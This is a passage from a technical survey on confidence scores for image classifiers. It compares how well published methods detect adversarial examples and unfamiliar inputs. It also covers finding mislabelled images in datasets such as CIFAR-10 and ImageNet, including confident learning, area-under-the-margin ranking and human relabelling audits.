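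The two scores are meant to cover different cases. If an attacked picture's features are far from those of the wrong class, its density score should be low. If they are close to those of the wrong class but near the decision boundary, its dropout variance should be high. Feinman and colleagues expect the most difficulty detecting pictures whose features are close to those of the wrong class and far from the boundary.

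They attacked test pictures that their networks had classified correctly, and made a noisy version of each with a random change of matching size. A logistic regression then combined the two scores to separate attacked pictures from clean and noisy ones. These are the CIFAR-10 results:

| Attack | Variance higher than for the original | Density lower than for the original | AUROC of the combined score |
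|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 74.7% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| Many steps, stops once the prediction changes (BIM-A) | 83.4% | 76.4% | 81.1% |
| Many steps, continues well beyond that (BIM-B) | 4.0% | 98.8% | 95.4% |
| Changes few pixels (JSMA) | 93.5% | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| Changes few pixels (C&W) | 92.9% | 92.4% | 92.2% |

The two BIM attacks differ only in when they stop, but they have opposite effects on the variance. When the attack continues past the decision boundary, the dropout passes agree on the wrong class, and the variance is lower for 96% of the attacked pictures than for the originals. Density can still reveal these pictures, possibly because continuing to raise the wrong class's logit moves the features past that class's training pictures.

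Across all the attacks, the combined score had an AUROC of 92.6% on MNIST, 90.2% on house numbers and 85.5% on CIFAR-10. But the logistic regression was trained on examples of the same attacks, so these figures are weak evidence of how well it would detect a different one.

### Entropy and mutual information

Smith and Gal examined which measures of uncertainty respond when an image lies off the data manifold. They blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes in two ways. Averaging the pixels gives an off-manifold image of two overlaid digits. Averaging the digits' codes from an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) gives something closer to a single ambiguous digit.

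Entropy was high for both kinds of halfway picture, the ambiguous digits and the double exposures. Mutual information was high for the double exposures but low for the ambiguous digits, so it is the better measure of distance from the manifold. However, a detector based on it would also flag a double exposure that nobody made to fool the classifier.

Mutual information can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder to compress each image to two numbers, so they could map the codes and mark the network's uncertainty at every point. Far from the training digits, the map had "holes" where the decoded pictures were nonsense but the network was confident, including one that it classified as a 2. An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of these holes.

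They then tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs, with clean and noisy photographs as the negative cases. The table gives the AUROC for the smaller of two attack strengths:

| Attack | Entropy, single pass | Entropy, dropout average | Mutual information | Mutual information, successful attacks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 43.9% | 42.6% | 55.7% | 49.7% |
| Many steps (BIM) | 32.2% | 7.1% | 72.8% | 73.3% |
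| Many steps with momentum (MIM) | 34.7% | 4.8% | 65.7% | 66.9% |

Only mutual information detects adversarial examples better than chance, but it does no better than chance on one-step attacks that changed the prediction. Entropy does far worse than chance on the two many-step attacks, which means the network was usually more certain about attacked photographs than about the others.

Attacked photographs can have both lower entropy and higher mutual information than clean ones. Suppose all 20 dropout passes give an ambiguous clean photograph probabilities of (0.7, 0.3). The entropy is 0.61 and the mutual information is 0. For an attacked photograph, suppose 19 passes give (0.99, 0.01) and one gives (0.5, 0.5). The entropy of the average prediction falls to 0.15, but the mutual information rises to 0.06 because one pass differs from the rest.

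Reversing the entropy score would turn its AUROC of 7.1% into 92.9%, much better than mutual information's. The reversed score would flag the photographs with the most confident predictions. It would work only against attacks that produce very high confidence, and its false alarms would include the clearest ordinary photographs.

### How confident the attacked prediction is

How well the MSP or entropy detects an attack depends on how far past the boundary the attack goes. Take a classifier with two classes, and a clean picture for which the correct logit is 5 higher than the other:

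| Picture | Lead of the predicted class's logit | Prediction | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | correct | 0.993 |
| Attack that barely crosses the boundary | 0.1 | wrong | 0.525 |
| Attack that goes further | 8 | wrong | 0.9997 |

Rejecting predictions with confidence below 0.8 catches the attack that barely crosses the boundary but misses the other. If every clean picture scored between these two attacks, the AUROC would be 100% for attacks like the first and 0% for attacks like the second. With equal numbers of each, it would be 50%, even though no attacked picture had the same score as a clean one. An AUROC for "adversarial examples" therefore means little unless it is reported with the model's confidence on the attacked pictures.

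In *ML-LOO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019) found a related problem with detectors that use features, using a CIFAR-10 network. They varied an attack's confidence by setting how far the wrong class's logit had to lead the others. The low-confidence version required no lead, the mixed version required a random lead between 1 and 29, and the high-confidence version required a lead of 50, which is large enough for a computer to round the wrong class's softmax value to exactly 1.

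"ML-LOO: Detecting Adversarial Examples with Feature Attribution" compared four detectors. The first three were Feinman and colleagues' combination of density and dropout, Mahalanobis distance, and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which describes how training pictures are spread around a picture's features. The fourth was the paper's own method, ML-LOO, which sets each pixel value to zero in turn, records how much the output changes, and measures how widely these changes vary. It does the same for neurons in several layers, because the middle layers may still show uncertainty when the final prediction is confident.

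The table gives each detector's AUROC in an ordinary test with one attack setting, and then its results after training on mixed-confidence attacks:

| Detector | One setting | Mixed training, low confidence | Mixed training, mixed confidence | Mixed training, high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and dropout | 62.3% | 62.3% | 62.0% | 82.9% |
| LID | 99.0% | 44.5% | 64.9% | 81.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.2% | 64.1% | 64.0% | 96.6% |
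| ML-LOO | 99.5% | 71.1% | 84.0% | 98.8% |

LID and Mahalanobis distance score almost perfectly in the ordinary test but more than 30 points lower on mixed-confidence attacks. At a threshold that flags 5% of clean pictures, the Mahalanobis detector caught 95% of attacked pictures in the ordinary test and 14% in the mixed-confidence test.

The first two columns probably describe the same low-confidence pictures, since the density and dropout detector has identical results in both at every threshold Yang and colleagues report. If so, the other detectors did worse on these pictures only because their training examples now varied in confidence. This variation probably hurt them because low-confidence and high-confidence attacks move the features differently, so one rule cannot fit both. LID's AUROC was 44.5% at low confidence and 81.6% at high confidence, which is consistent with this explanation.

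These detectors all did best on the high-confidence version of the attack, which would be the hardest version to detect with the MSP. The density and dropout result is well below the 92.2% that Feinman and colleagues reported for a C&W attack on CIFAR-10, though they used a different version of the attack and a different network.

### What a strong detector would imply

A detector can have a high AUROC against an attack that rarely changes the classifier's prediction. Malinin and Gales therefore count an attack as successful only if it both changes the prediction and escapes detection. If an attacker tries 100 images, changes the prediction for 60 and gets 15 of those past the detector, the joint success rate is 15%. This rate covers only the attacks that have been tested.

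Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, uses a stricter standard. A detector is robust on a picture at distance $\epsilon$ if it classifies the clean picture correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either rejects it or still gives the correct class. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ and never rejects anything. Given a possibly altered picture $\hat{x}$, the classifier works as follows:

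1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If it gives a class, output that class.
2. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, search for any picture within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ that it accepts, and output the class it gives that picture.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust at distance 8 and the attacker has moved a picture by 4 to produce $\hat{x}$. There is always a picture for the search in step 2 to find, because the clean original is at distance 4 from $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. If the search finds a different picture, that picture is at most 4 from $\hat{x}$ and so at most 8 from the original. The detector is robust within that distance, so any picture it accepts there gets the correct class.

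Error-correcting codes work the same way. If a sender repeats every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two errors in a triple, because two errors cannot turn 000 into 111. The receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the closer of 000 and 111.

The classifier is impractical because, for a neural network, the search in step 2 is an intractable optimisation problem. But Tramèr points out that the classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and existing evidence suggests that a lack of data limits robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, training on adversarial examples can already reach 100% robust accuracy on the training pictures, but not on new ones. A very strong detector would therefore imply a breakthrough in robust classification.

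To check published claims, Tramèr estimated each detector's robust accuracy by subtracting three error rates from 100%: the share of clean pictures the detector rejects, the share of attacked pictures it misses, and the classifier's ordinary error rate. A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues rejected 20% of clean pictures and missed 19% of attacked ones, and its classifier's error rate was 5%. These figures imply a robust accuracy of at least 56% at a distance of 4. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10%, even at the smaller distance of 2.

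For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed performance implied a classifier better than any known at the time. The difference was small for Feinman and colleagues' detector, whose claim implied a robust accuracy of 43%, compared with 36% for the best known classifier. For a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, the figures were 81% and 59%. Most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, whereas robustness requires withstanding every alteration within the given distance. Detectors have often failed against attackers who knew about them.

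The argument does not prove that any particular claim is false, because computing power might help robust classification, and Tramèr says nobody knows whether it does. But results with mathematical guarantees closely match the predicted factor of two. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 4/255 per pixel, and a detector had 37% against changes of up to 8/255.

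The check also cannot be applied to a paper that reports only an AUROC, because an AUROC does not give the error rates at any one threshold.

### Confidence after robust training

Engineers can train a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels instead of adding a detector. This is called adversarial training. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robustly trained networks with ordinary networks of the same designs. It used the MSP as the score and tested the networks against two attacks, PGD, which takes many steps and uses full knowledge of the network, and Squares, which makes random changes using only the network's outputs.

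On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the robust networks were generally less confident than the ordinary ones, even on clean pictures. Under PGD attacks, the ordinary networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. Their MSP completely failed to separate correct predictions on clean pictures from wrong ones on attacked pictures, while the MSP of the robust networks could detect these attacks.

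Ordinary and robust networks detected Squares attacks about equally well, and neither caught all of them. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks have adapted to the type of attack used in their training, which usually resembles PGD. Another possible explanation is that Squares stops as soon as the prediction changes, which should leave many pictures just past the decision boundary, where even an ordinary network has a low MSP.

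Low confidence alone does not make a network's score useful. Four of the CIFAR-10 networks, two robustly trained and two not, were much less confident than the rest because of their design. They were less confident in their correct predictions as well as their wrong ones, which does not help a threshold separate the two. By contrast, changing how the network reduces the resolution of its internal images, combined with adversarial training, improved the AUROC under both attacks and left it similar on clean pictures.

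Grabinski and colleagues also report that robust training reduces the expected calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 pictures from 67% to 19%. If the ordinary networks are both accurate and confident, the 67% cannot be the average gap defined earlier, because that gap could not exceed 20% when accuracy and average confidence are both at least 90%. The paper's formula covers a family of measures, so the figure may be for a different one, such as the largest gap in any bin.

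On clean ImageNet pictures, an ordinary network's MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions better than the MSP of any robustly trained network tested, though only a few robust networks were compared. A user who expects few attacks might therefore get a more useful confidence score from ordinary training.

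## Finding mislabelled images

A confident wrong prediction slips past a detector that looks for low scores. For someone checking a dataset, however, a confident prediction that contradicts the recorded label is the best lead available. The usual search has four steps:

1. Compute softmax values for every labelled image, using a network that did not train on that image.
2. Keep the images for which the network confidently predicts a class other than the recorded one.
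3. Rank these images, with the strongest disagreement first.
4. Have people inspect the images in that order and decide which labels are wrong.

Finlay and Oberman tried this on a small scale by searching for images with high loss and low entropy, where the model confidently disagrees with the label. (The caption of their figure reverses the direction given in the text, but only the text's version selects confident disagreements.) All six of their examples had label problems, including a wallaby labelled as a wombat, but six images are too few to establish the method's precision. If only 61% of such disagreements were label problems, all six images in a sample that size would still have them about one time in twenty. Finlay and Oberman also don't report recall, the share of all wrong labels that a search finds.

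### How precision depends on accuracy

Take a dataset of 10,000 images in which 50 labels, or 0.5%, are wrong, and suppose the network's errors are independent of the label errors. The network will contradict nearly all of the 50 wrong labels. It will also contradict a correct label whenever it makes a mistake of its own, so the precision of the search depends on its true accuracy:

| True accuracy | Wrong labels contradicted | Correct labels contradicted | Share of disagreements that are label errors |
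|---|---|---|---|
| 99.8% | 50 | 20 | 71% |
| 99.5% | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 95% | 50 | 498 | 9% |
| 21% | 50 | 7,861 | 0.6% |

If $\varepsilon$ is the share of wrong labels and $a$ the true accuracy, the last column is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)(1-a)}$$

This is why the search needs a confidence score. The ResNet-152 that Oberman and colleagues tested was 99.5% accurate in its most confident bin and 21.1% accurate in its least confident one. If 0.5% of the labels in each bin were wrong, a person checking the images where the network disagreed with the label would find a wrong label in about one of every two from the first bin, but only in about one of every 160 from the second. The first bin may be even better for finding wrong labels, because measured accuracy counts it as a mistake when the network disagrees with a wrong label. In the first row of the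 table, a network with a true accuracy of 99.8% would have a measured accuracy of 99.3%.

The independence assumption makes the method look better than it is. If the network has learned to reproduce half of the 50 wrong labels, its predictions contradict only the other 25. Precision in the first row then falls from 71% to 56%, and no threshold will flag the 25 labels that the network reproduces.

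### Ranking by two probabilities

Bäuerle, Neumann and Ropinski (2018), in *Classifier-Guided Visual Correction of Noisy Labels for Image Classification Tasks*, rank suspect images by relating the probability of the top class to the probability of the recorded label $y$:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_i p_i + (1 - p_y)}{2}$$

When the prediction differs from the label, this score equals $(1 - \text{margin})/2$, so it ranks the disagreements in the same order as the margin described earlier. A literal ratio of the top class's probability to the label's would rank them differently. Suppose a network gives one image's top class 0.50 and its label 0.0001, and gives another's top class 0.98 and its label 0.001. The ratios are 5,000 and 980, but the scores are 0.75 and 0.99. The ratio can be very high just because the label's probability is tiny, whereas a score near 1 also requires the network to be confident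 in another class.

They also count how many images have label $a$ and prediction $b$, for every pair of classes. A large count may mean that an annotator misunderstood a class, for example by calling every goose a duck, or that the classifier is bad at telling the two classes apart.

With a network that was 99.3% accurate on MNIST, they had to inspect only 490 of 70,000 digits, and they found a 3 labelled as a 5. On CIFAR-10 they used a deliberately simple network that was 77% accurate, which left almost 14,000 images to inspect. If about 0.5% of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong, as a later audit suggests, only around 2% of those images could be label errors. They found a frog labelled as a cat. With a network this weak, finding label errors depends mostly on the ranking.

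### Confident learning

A single confidence threshold treats all classes alike, although a network may be much surer about some than others. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set a separate threshold for each class:

1. Divide the data into four parts, and predict each part with a network trained on the other three.
2. For each class $j$, average the probability of $j$ over the images labelled $j$. This average is the threshold $t_j$.
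3. For each image, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold, and take the most probable of them as the estimated true class. If no class reaches its threshold, leave the image out.
4. Count the images for every pair of recorded label and estimated class. The resulting table is called the confident joint, and the images counted under a class other than their label are the suspected errors.

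The invented images below show how this differs from simply comparing the prediction with the label. The thresholds are 0.9 for dog, 0.5 for wolf and 0.3 for fox.

| Recorded label | p(dog) | p(wolf) | p(fox) | Prediction differs from label? | Confident learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wolf | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 | yes | leaves it out |
| dog | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | yes | counts it as a wolf |
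| dog | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.40 | no | counts it as a fox |

The network usually gives dogs very high scores, so a dog score of 0.60 is weak evidence that the image shows a dog. It rarely gives foxes high scores, so a fox score of 0.40 is strong evidence that the image shows a fox, even though the label and the network's first choice are both "dog".

The method then scales up the counts to cover the images it left out. Suppose 1,000 images carry the label "dog", and the method counts 760 of them as dogs and 40 as foxes. The 40 are 5% of those counted, so the method estimates that 50 of the 1,000 are foxes. Adding up these estimates gives an estimated total number of label errors, and a user can then inspect that many images, starting with those that have the lowest margins.

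Confident learning provably finds all the wrong labels and no others under certain conditions, mainly that errors in the network's probabilities never push an image across a threshold and that the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true class. The second condition allows annotators to confuse leopards with jaguars more often than with bathtubs, but it fails if they mislabel blurred leopards more often than sharp ones, as they surely do.

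The confident joint can also reveal problems with the list of classes. On ImageNet, it estimated that 645 images of missiles were mislabelled as "projectile". A missile is a projectile, so these labels may be defensible, and the problem is having both classes.

### Human-verified error rates

The test-set audit by Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to ten datasets and had paid workers check the results. Six of the datasets contain images:

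| Dataset | Images checked | Recorded label rejected | Workers agreed on the suggested class | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 (15%) | 10 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 (20%) | 18 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 (26%) | 318 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 458 (19%) | 221 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 (54%) | 1,428 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | 2,500 | 1,870 (75%) | 1,047 | 10.12% |

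QuickDraw contains 50 million sketches, so the workers checked only a sample, and QuickDraw's error rate is extrapolated from it. Across all ten datasets, including text and audio, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels on average, and the mean error rate was at least 3.3%.

Some of the labels that the workers upheld were for unusual views of a class, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a runway seen from a cockpit. The network had misclassified these images with high confidence.

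The error rates are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged images. Experts reviewed about one flagged and one unflagged image from each ImageNet class to find out how many errors confident learning had missed. They spent an average of 67 seconds per label, compared with 5 seconds for the workers.

| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| The suggested class is right | 17.7% | 3.2% |
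| Both classes are present | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither class is present | 10.6% | 3.7% |
| Any of these | 41.4% | 16.0% |

A flagged image was only 2.6 times as likely to have a label problem as an unflagged one. Since 89% of the images were unflagged, most of the problems were among them. Weighting the two groups by size gives a recall of about 24%, or 33% if images that show both classes don't count as errors. Confident learning does better on errors where the suggested class is right, which were more than five times as common among flagged images as among unflagged ones.

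### How many ImageNet labels are wrong?

Northcutt and colleagues conclude from the expert review that about 20% of ImageNet's validation labels are wrong, over three times the share that the workers had verified. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for 150 images out of 10,000, no annotator selected the recorded label. Two projects have since relabelled all 50,000 validation images. For ReaL, raters accepted or rejected classes proposed by a set of models, and for ReImageNet, annotators drew a box around each noticeable object. Guo (2026) computed error rates from both sets of new labels in *Hard or Mislabeled?*.

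| Check | What counts as a wrong label | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| *From ImageNet to Image Classification* | No annotator selects it | 1.5% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, workers | Flagged, and fewer than three of five workers accept it | 5.8% |
| ReImageNet | No boxed object belongs to the class | 11.1% |
| ReaL | It is not among the classes that raters accepted | 15.7% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, experts | Another class fits instead or as well, or neither class fits | about 20% |

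Much of the spread in these estimates comes from images that show several classes. ReImageNet counts a label as correct if its class appears anywhere in the image. If the expert review used the same rule, its estimate would fall to about 9%, close to ReImageNet's 11.1%.

ReaL and ReImageNet reject similar numbers of labels, but often not the same ones. They agree on 86% of labels, which, given their error rates, implies that both reject only about 6%. A detector's measured precision and recall therefore depend on which relabelling is treated as correct. Wrong labels also distort tests of the confidence scores themselves.

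### Searching with many networks

Guo's main experiment supplies the recall figures that most earlier work lacks. It starts with ResNet-50, which contradicts about a quarter of ImageNet's validation labels, and then requires up to 66 networks to contradict a label before keeping the image. The first two columns come from Guo, with ReImageNet as the truth, and the recall follows from them:

| Keep an image if | Share of images kept | Precision | Recall |
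|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 contradicts the label | 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| All 66 networks contradict it | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

Requiring all the networks to agree more than doubles the precision but misses two thirds of the errors that ResNet-50 alone would find. It is also hardly better than ranking the images by the networks' average probability for the recorded label. When Guo did this and kept the same number of images, 58% had wrong labels.

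Of the images that all 66 networks get wrong, another 26% are correctly labelled but show several labelled objects. Only 11% are correctly labelled and show a single object.

People who build hard benchmarks by keeping the images that strong classifiers get wrong also collect label errors, because the same method is a way to find them. ImageNet-Hard, for example, contains images that CLIP misclassified in all of 324 zoomed crops. According to ReImageNet, 32% of the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard have no correct label among the accepted answers.

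On CIFAR-10, where Guo takes the most common of about 50 human votes as the truth, only 0.8% of the test labels are wrong.

### When the network has memorised the label

A large network can fit even randomly assigned labels, so its predictions on its own training images may match nearly every wrong label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on CIFAR-10N, the CIFAR-10 training images with new human labels. In its noisiest version, 40.2% of the labels are wrong. After two epochs (passes through the training data), the loss still separated wrong labels from right ones. After 40 epochs, two different networks had fitted at least 99% of the wrong labels, and checking for predictions that differed from the label found 1% of the errors with one network and none with the other.

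Holding images out of training, as confident learning does, avoids this problem at the cost of several extra trainings. Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, instead record how each training image behaves before the network has memorised it. Their margin uses logits. At epoch $t$ it is the logit of the recorded label minus the largest other logit, and the area under the margin (AUM) is the average over $T$ epochs:

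$$\text{AUM}(x, y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(z_y^{(t)} - \max_{i \ne y} z_i^{(t)}\right)$$

If a bird is labelled "dog", other birds in the training data push the network towards "bird", and only this image pushes it towards "dog". Its margins at four epochs might be −4, −3, −1 and 2, for an AUM of −1.5. A correctly labelled dog of a rare breed might have margins of −1, 1, 2 and 2, for an AUM of 1. Both images end with a margin of 2, so only their earlier margins distinguish them.

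The right cut-off varies between datasets, so Pleiss and colleagues create some errors whose AUM they can measure. With $c$ classes and $N$ images, they relabel $N/(c+1)$ random images as members of an extra, fake class. For their CIFAR-10 training set of 45,000 images, that is about 4,090. They stop training just before the first reduction in the learning rate, because the network starts to memorise difficult images after that. They then treat an image as suspect if its AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile for the fake class. A second run with different fake labels checks the images relabelled in the first, and the two runs together take about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

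With 40% of CIFAR-10's labels replaced by random ones, training on every image gave a test error of 43.3%. Removing the images with a low area under the margin (AUM) reduced it to 12.5%, and removing exactly the mislabelled images would have given 9.7%. On the original datasets, the method removed 3.0% of CIFAR-10, 13.0% of CIFAR-100 and 2.7% of ImageNet. These shares are poor estimates of the label-error rate. The CIFAR-10 figure is several times the rate that people have verified on the test set, while the ImageNet figure is well below human estimates. Removing images with low AUM may help even when their labels are right, because the images are ambiguous. With 20% random labels on CIFAR-100, it gave a test error of 34.5%, slightly lower than the 35.5% from removing exactly the mislabelled images.

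Someone who takes over a finished network may have neither its training history nor the budget to train it again. Li and colleagues designed their method for this case. For each training image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to some of the network's weights, take absolute values and divide by the total:

$$q(y) = \frac{|g(y)|}{\lVert g(y) \rVert_1}$$

Memorising a label makes the gradient small, but dividing the gradient by its total preserves its pattern regardless of size. The pattern depends on both the image's content and its label, so the pattern for a cat labelled "dog" fits neither the average for cats nor the average for dogs. The method changes the image's label to the closest other class and recomputes the pattern. If the new pattern fits the new class better than the old pattern fitted the old class, the method flags the image.

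On the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, with both networks fully trained, this method found 72% of the wrong labels with 97% precision using the first network, and 61% with 98% precision using the second. Confident learning reached a similar AUROC but took about 100 times as much computation. The precision depends partly on how common wrong labels are. The first network's results imply that the method wrongly flags about 1.5% of correct labels. If that rate and the 72% detection rate held for a dataset with 0.5% wrong labels, the method would flag about 36 wrong labels and 149 correct ones in every 10,000, a precision of 19%. The rate of wrongly flagged labels might be lower on cleaner data, since the class averages would be cleaner too.

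### Mistakes that recur throughout the data

Holding images out does not help when the same mistake recurs throughout the data, and AUM can fail too. Pleiss and colleagues gave 40% of the images in each CIFAR-10 class the label of the next class. If 40% of birds are labelled "dog", the network learns to give every bird a probability of about 0.6 for "bird" and 0.4 for "dog". The margins of wrong labels are then much closer to those of right labels, and well above those of the fake class, so the cut-off misses many errors. Removing the images that AUM flagged reduced the test error only from 43.7% to 41.3%, whereas removing all the mislabelled images and no others would have reduced it to 10.8%.

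Label errors in real datasets can be systematic. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* traces the dataset's errors to unspecified category boundaries, so they recur in the same direction in the training, validation and test sets. Confident learning, AUM and loss-based methods all assume that errors are rare, and the audit had to rely on human review to establish the error rate.

ImageNet is probably a milder case. Guo's figures imply that ResNet-50 predicts about 37% of the labels that ReImageNet rejects, although it did not train on those images. In some of these cases the relabelling may be wrong, but many probably reflect labelling habits that the network learned from the training set.

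More accurate networks may learn such habits better. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on the ImageNet images where workers had agreed on the suggested class. NASNet-large ranked first at predicting the original wrong labels and 29th at predicting the corrected ones, while ResNet-18 ranked last on the original labels and first on the corrected ones. If this pattern is general, the network with the best test accuracy may be a worse choice for finding systematic errors. However, the comparison is biased because it used only images whose labels conflicted with a ResNet-50's predictions, which favours networks that make similar predictions.

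### Images with several classes or none

Many disagreements occur because an image has more than one valid label. According to ReImageNet, 30% of ImageNet's validation images have a correct label but show several labelled objects. In the earlier image of a laptop on a desk, the label "desk" and a confident prediction of "laptop" are both right. No score computed from a single-label softmax can separate this case from an error, because a higher probability for "laptop" leaves less for "desk". Even if reviewers can answer "both", the dataset needs a way to record it.

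When an image belongs to none of the known classes, the network's correction is wrong too, because it can only predict one of those classes. If the network spreads its probabilities evenly, confident learning leaves the image out and never flags it. The search could miss ImageNet's mislabelled Denison barb for this reason, or because the network has learned the mistake.

The suggested class can also mislead the people who check the labels. On the same set of flagged ImageNet images, workers chose the suggested class for 24.7%, while experts, who looked up unfamiliar classes, chose it for 17.7%. Workers chose "neither" for 6.4% and experts for 10.6%. Some of the workers' corrections therefore replace one wrong label with another.

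Vision-language models cannot yet replace careful people at finding mislabelled images. Guo had one annotator label images from ImageNet-A without seeing the recorded labels, and the result implied that 10% of those labels were wrong. Two vision-language models found errors in only 4.0% of the images and missed most of the errors that the annotator had found.

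## Experiments that test the same scores on several tasks

Most of the results so far come from experiments on one task, each with its own networks and pictures. They cannot show whether a score that does well on one task also does well on another. To find out, researchers have to apply the same scores to the same network on several tasks. Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, did this with three scores, and Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, did it with several more. The table shows which tasks these and three other studies covered:

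| Study | Misclassifications | Unfamiliar inputs | Adversarial examples | Label errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | yes | yes | – | – |
| Finlay and Oberman | yes | yes | yes | six examples |
| Aigrain and Detyniecki | artificial ones | yes | yes | – |
| Jaeger and colleagues | yes | yes | – | – |
| Capelli and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | – |

None of the five measures performance on all four tasks. Finlay and Oberman come closest, since they also counted how many COCO pictures and attacked pictures passed an MSP threshold. For ordinary errors, the notes to their code, *confident nn*, report an expected odds ratio for entropy of 13.6 on ImageNet, or 8.2 if a prediction counts as correct when the label is among the top five classes. For label errors, Finlay and Oberman offer only the six confident predictions that disagreed with the labels. *confident nn* remarks that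 a person would probably have given the same "incorrect" answers.

A study of all four tasks would need corrected labels. Without them, a confident and correct prediction for a mislabelled image counts as a success in label error detection and as a failure in misclassification detection.

### Three scores and eight kinds of failure

Aigrain and Detyniecki compared the MSP, the Trust Score and a method of their own on two networks, one trained on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. They used eight kinds of failure for each network:

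- **Errors.** The MNIST network was 99.65% accurate, which leaves only about 35 errors in 10,000 test pictures. Aigrain and Detyniecki therefore pasted a black square of 7 by 7 pixels onto test pictures and kept those that the network then got wrong. They did the same for CIFAR-10.
- **Unfamiliar inputs.** These were Gaussian noise, uniform noise, pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, and pictures from the other network's dataset.
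- **Adversarial examples.** The attacks were FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. Only successful attacks counted.

Their own method, Introspection-Net, is a small network with three layers that receives the logits and estimates whether the prediction is correct. Its training set contained 5,000 ordinary pictures and 700 examples of each kind of failure, so it had an advantage over the other two scores, which used no examples of failures. The table gives the results for the CIFAR-10 network, in percent. Each cell shows the AUROC first and the FPR95 second:

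| Kind of failure | MSP | Trust Score | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (black squares) | 67.6 / 78.2 | 65.8 / 82.9 | 69.8 / 75.4 |
| BIM | 14.4 / 99.9 | 56.1 / 99.7 | 97.9 / 7.3 |
| FGSM | 89.5 / 71.5 | 90.7 / 71.2 | 94.4 / 55.7 |
| DeepFool | 95.0 / 50.8 | 91.0 / 55.8 | 89.0 / 71.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 96.1 / 24.6 | 98.4 / 9.2 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
| Uniform noise | 85.6 / 89.4 | 95.4 / 33.2 | 99.9 / 0.0 |
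| MNIST digits | 92.6 / 47.6 | 89.0 / 65.4 | 99.7 / 0.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 92.4 / 46.5 | 90.7 / 50.1 | 99.1 / 3.3 |

The MSP's AUROC of 14.4% on BIM means that the network was more confident about the attacked picture than the correctly classified one in about six out of seven pairs.

Reversing the score would help only against attacks like BIM, as with the entropy scores for attacked photographs of cats and dogs. It would raise the AUROC on BIM to 85.6%, but reduce it from 95.0% to 5.0% on DeepFool and from 96.1% to 3.9% on Gaussian noise. The average MSP was 54.0% on DeepFool pictures and 94.8% on correctly classified ones.

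One kind of failure can also determine which score looks best overall. When a test mixes equal numbers of several kinds of failure, the AUROC for the mixture is the average of the separate AUROCs. Across all eight kinds, the average is 79.2% for the MSP and 84.6% for the Trust Score. Without BIM, the averages are 88.4% and 88.7%, so nearly all of the Trust Score's lead comes from that attack.

Introspection-Net does best on seven of the eight kinds but worst on DeepFool, although it trained on DeepFool examples. Its lead is also small on errors, where all three scores do poorly, probably because of the black squares. On ordinary CIFAR-10 errors, the MSP had an AUROC of 93% in Hendrycks and Gimpel's experiment and about 94% in a network trained by Jaeger and colleagues. Ordinary errors often involve pictures near the border between two classes, whereas a black square can hide the part of a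 picture that matters and leave the network confident in a wrong answer. The first row of the table is therefore weak evidence about misclassification detection.

### The same scores on digits

The results for the MNIST network are different again. These are the AUROCs, in percent:

| Kind of failure | MSP | Trust Score | Introspection-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors (black squares) | 86.3 | 86.5 | 87.8 |
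| BIM | 76.0 | 89.9 | 95.8 |
| FGSM | 85.6 | 88.6 | 97.9 |
| DeepFool | 98.1 | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.1 | 82.2 | 100.0 |
| Uniform noise | 21.2 | 95.1 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.4 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 93.7 | 96.0 | 99.8 |

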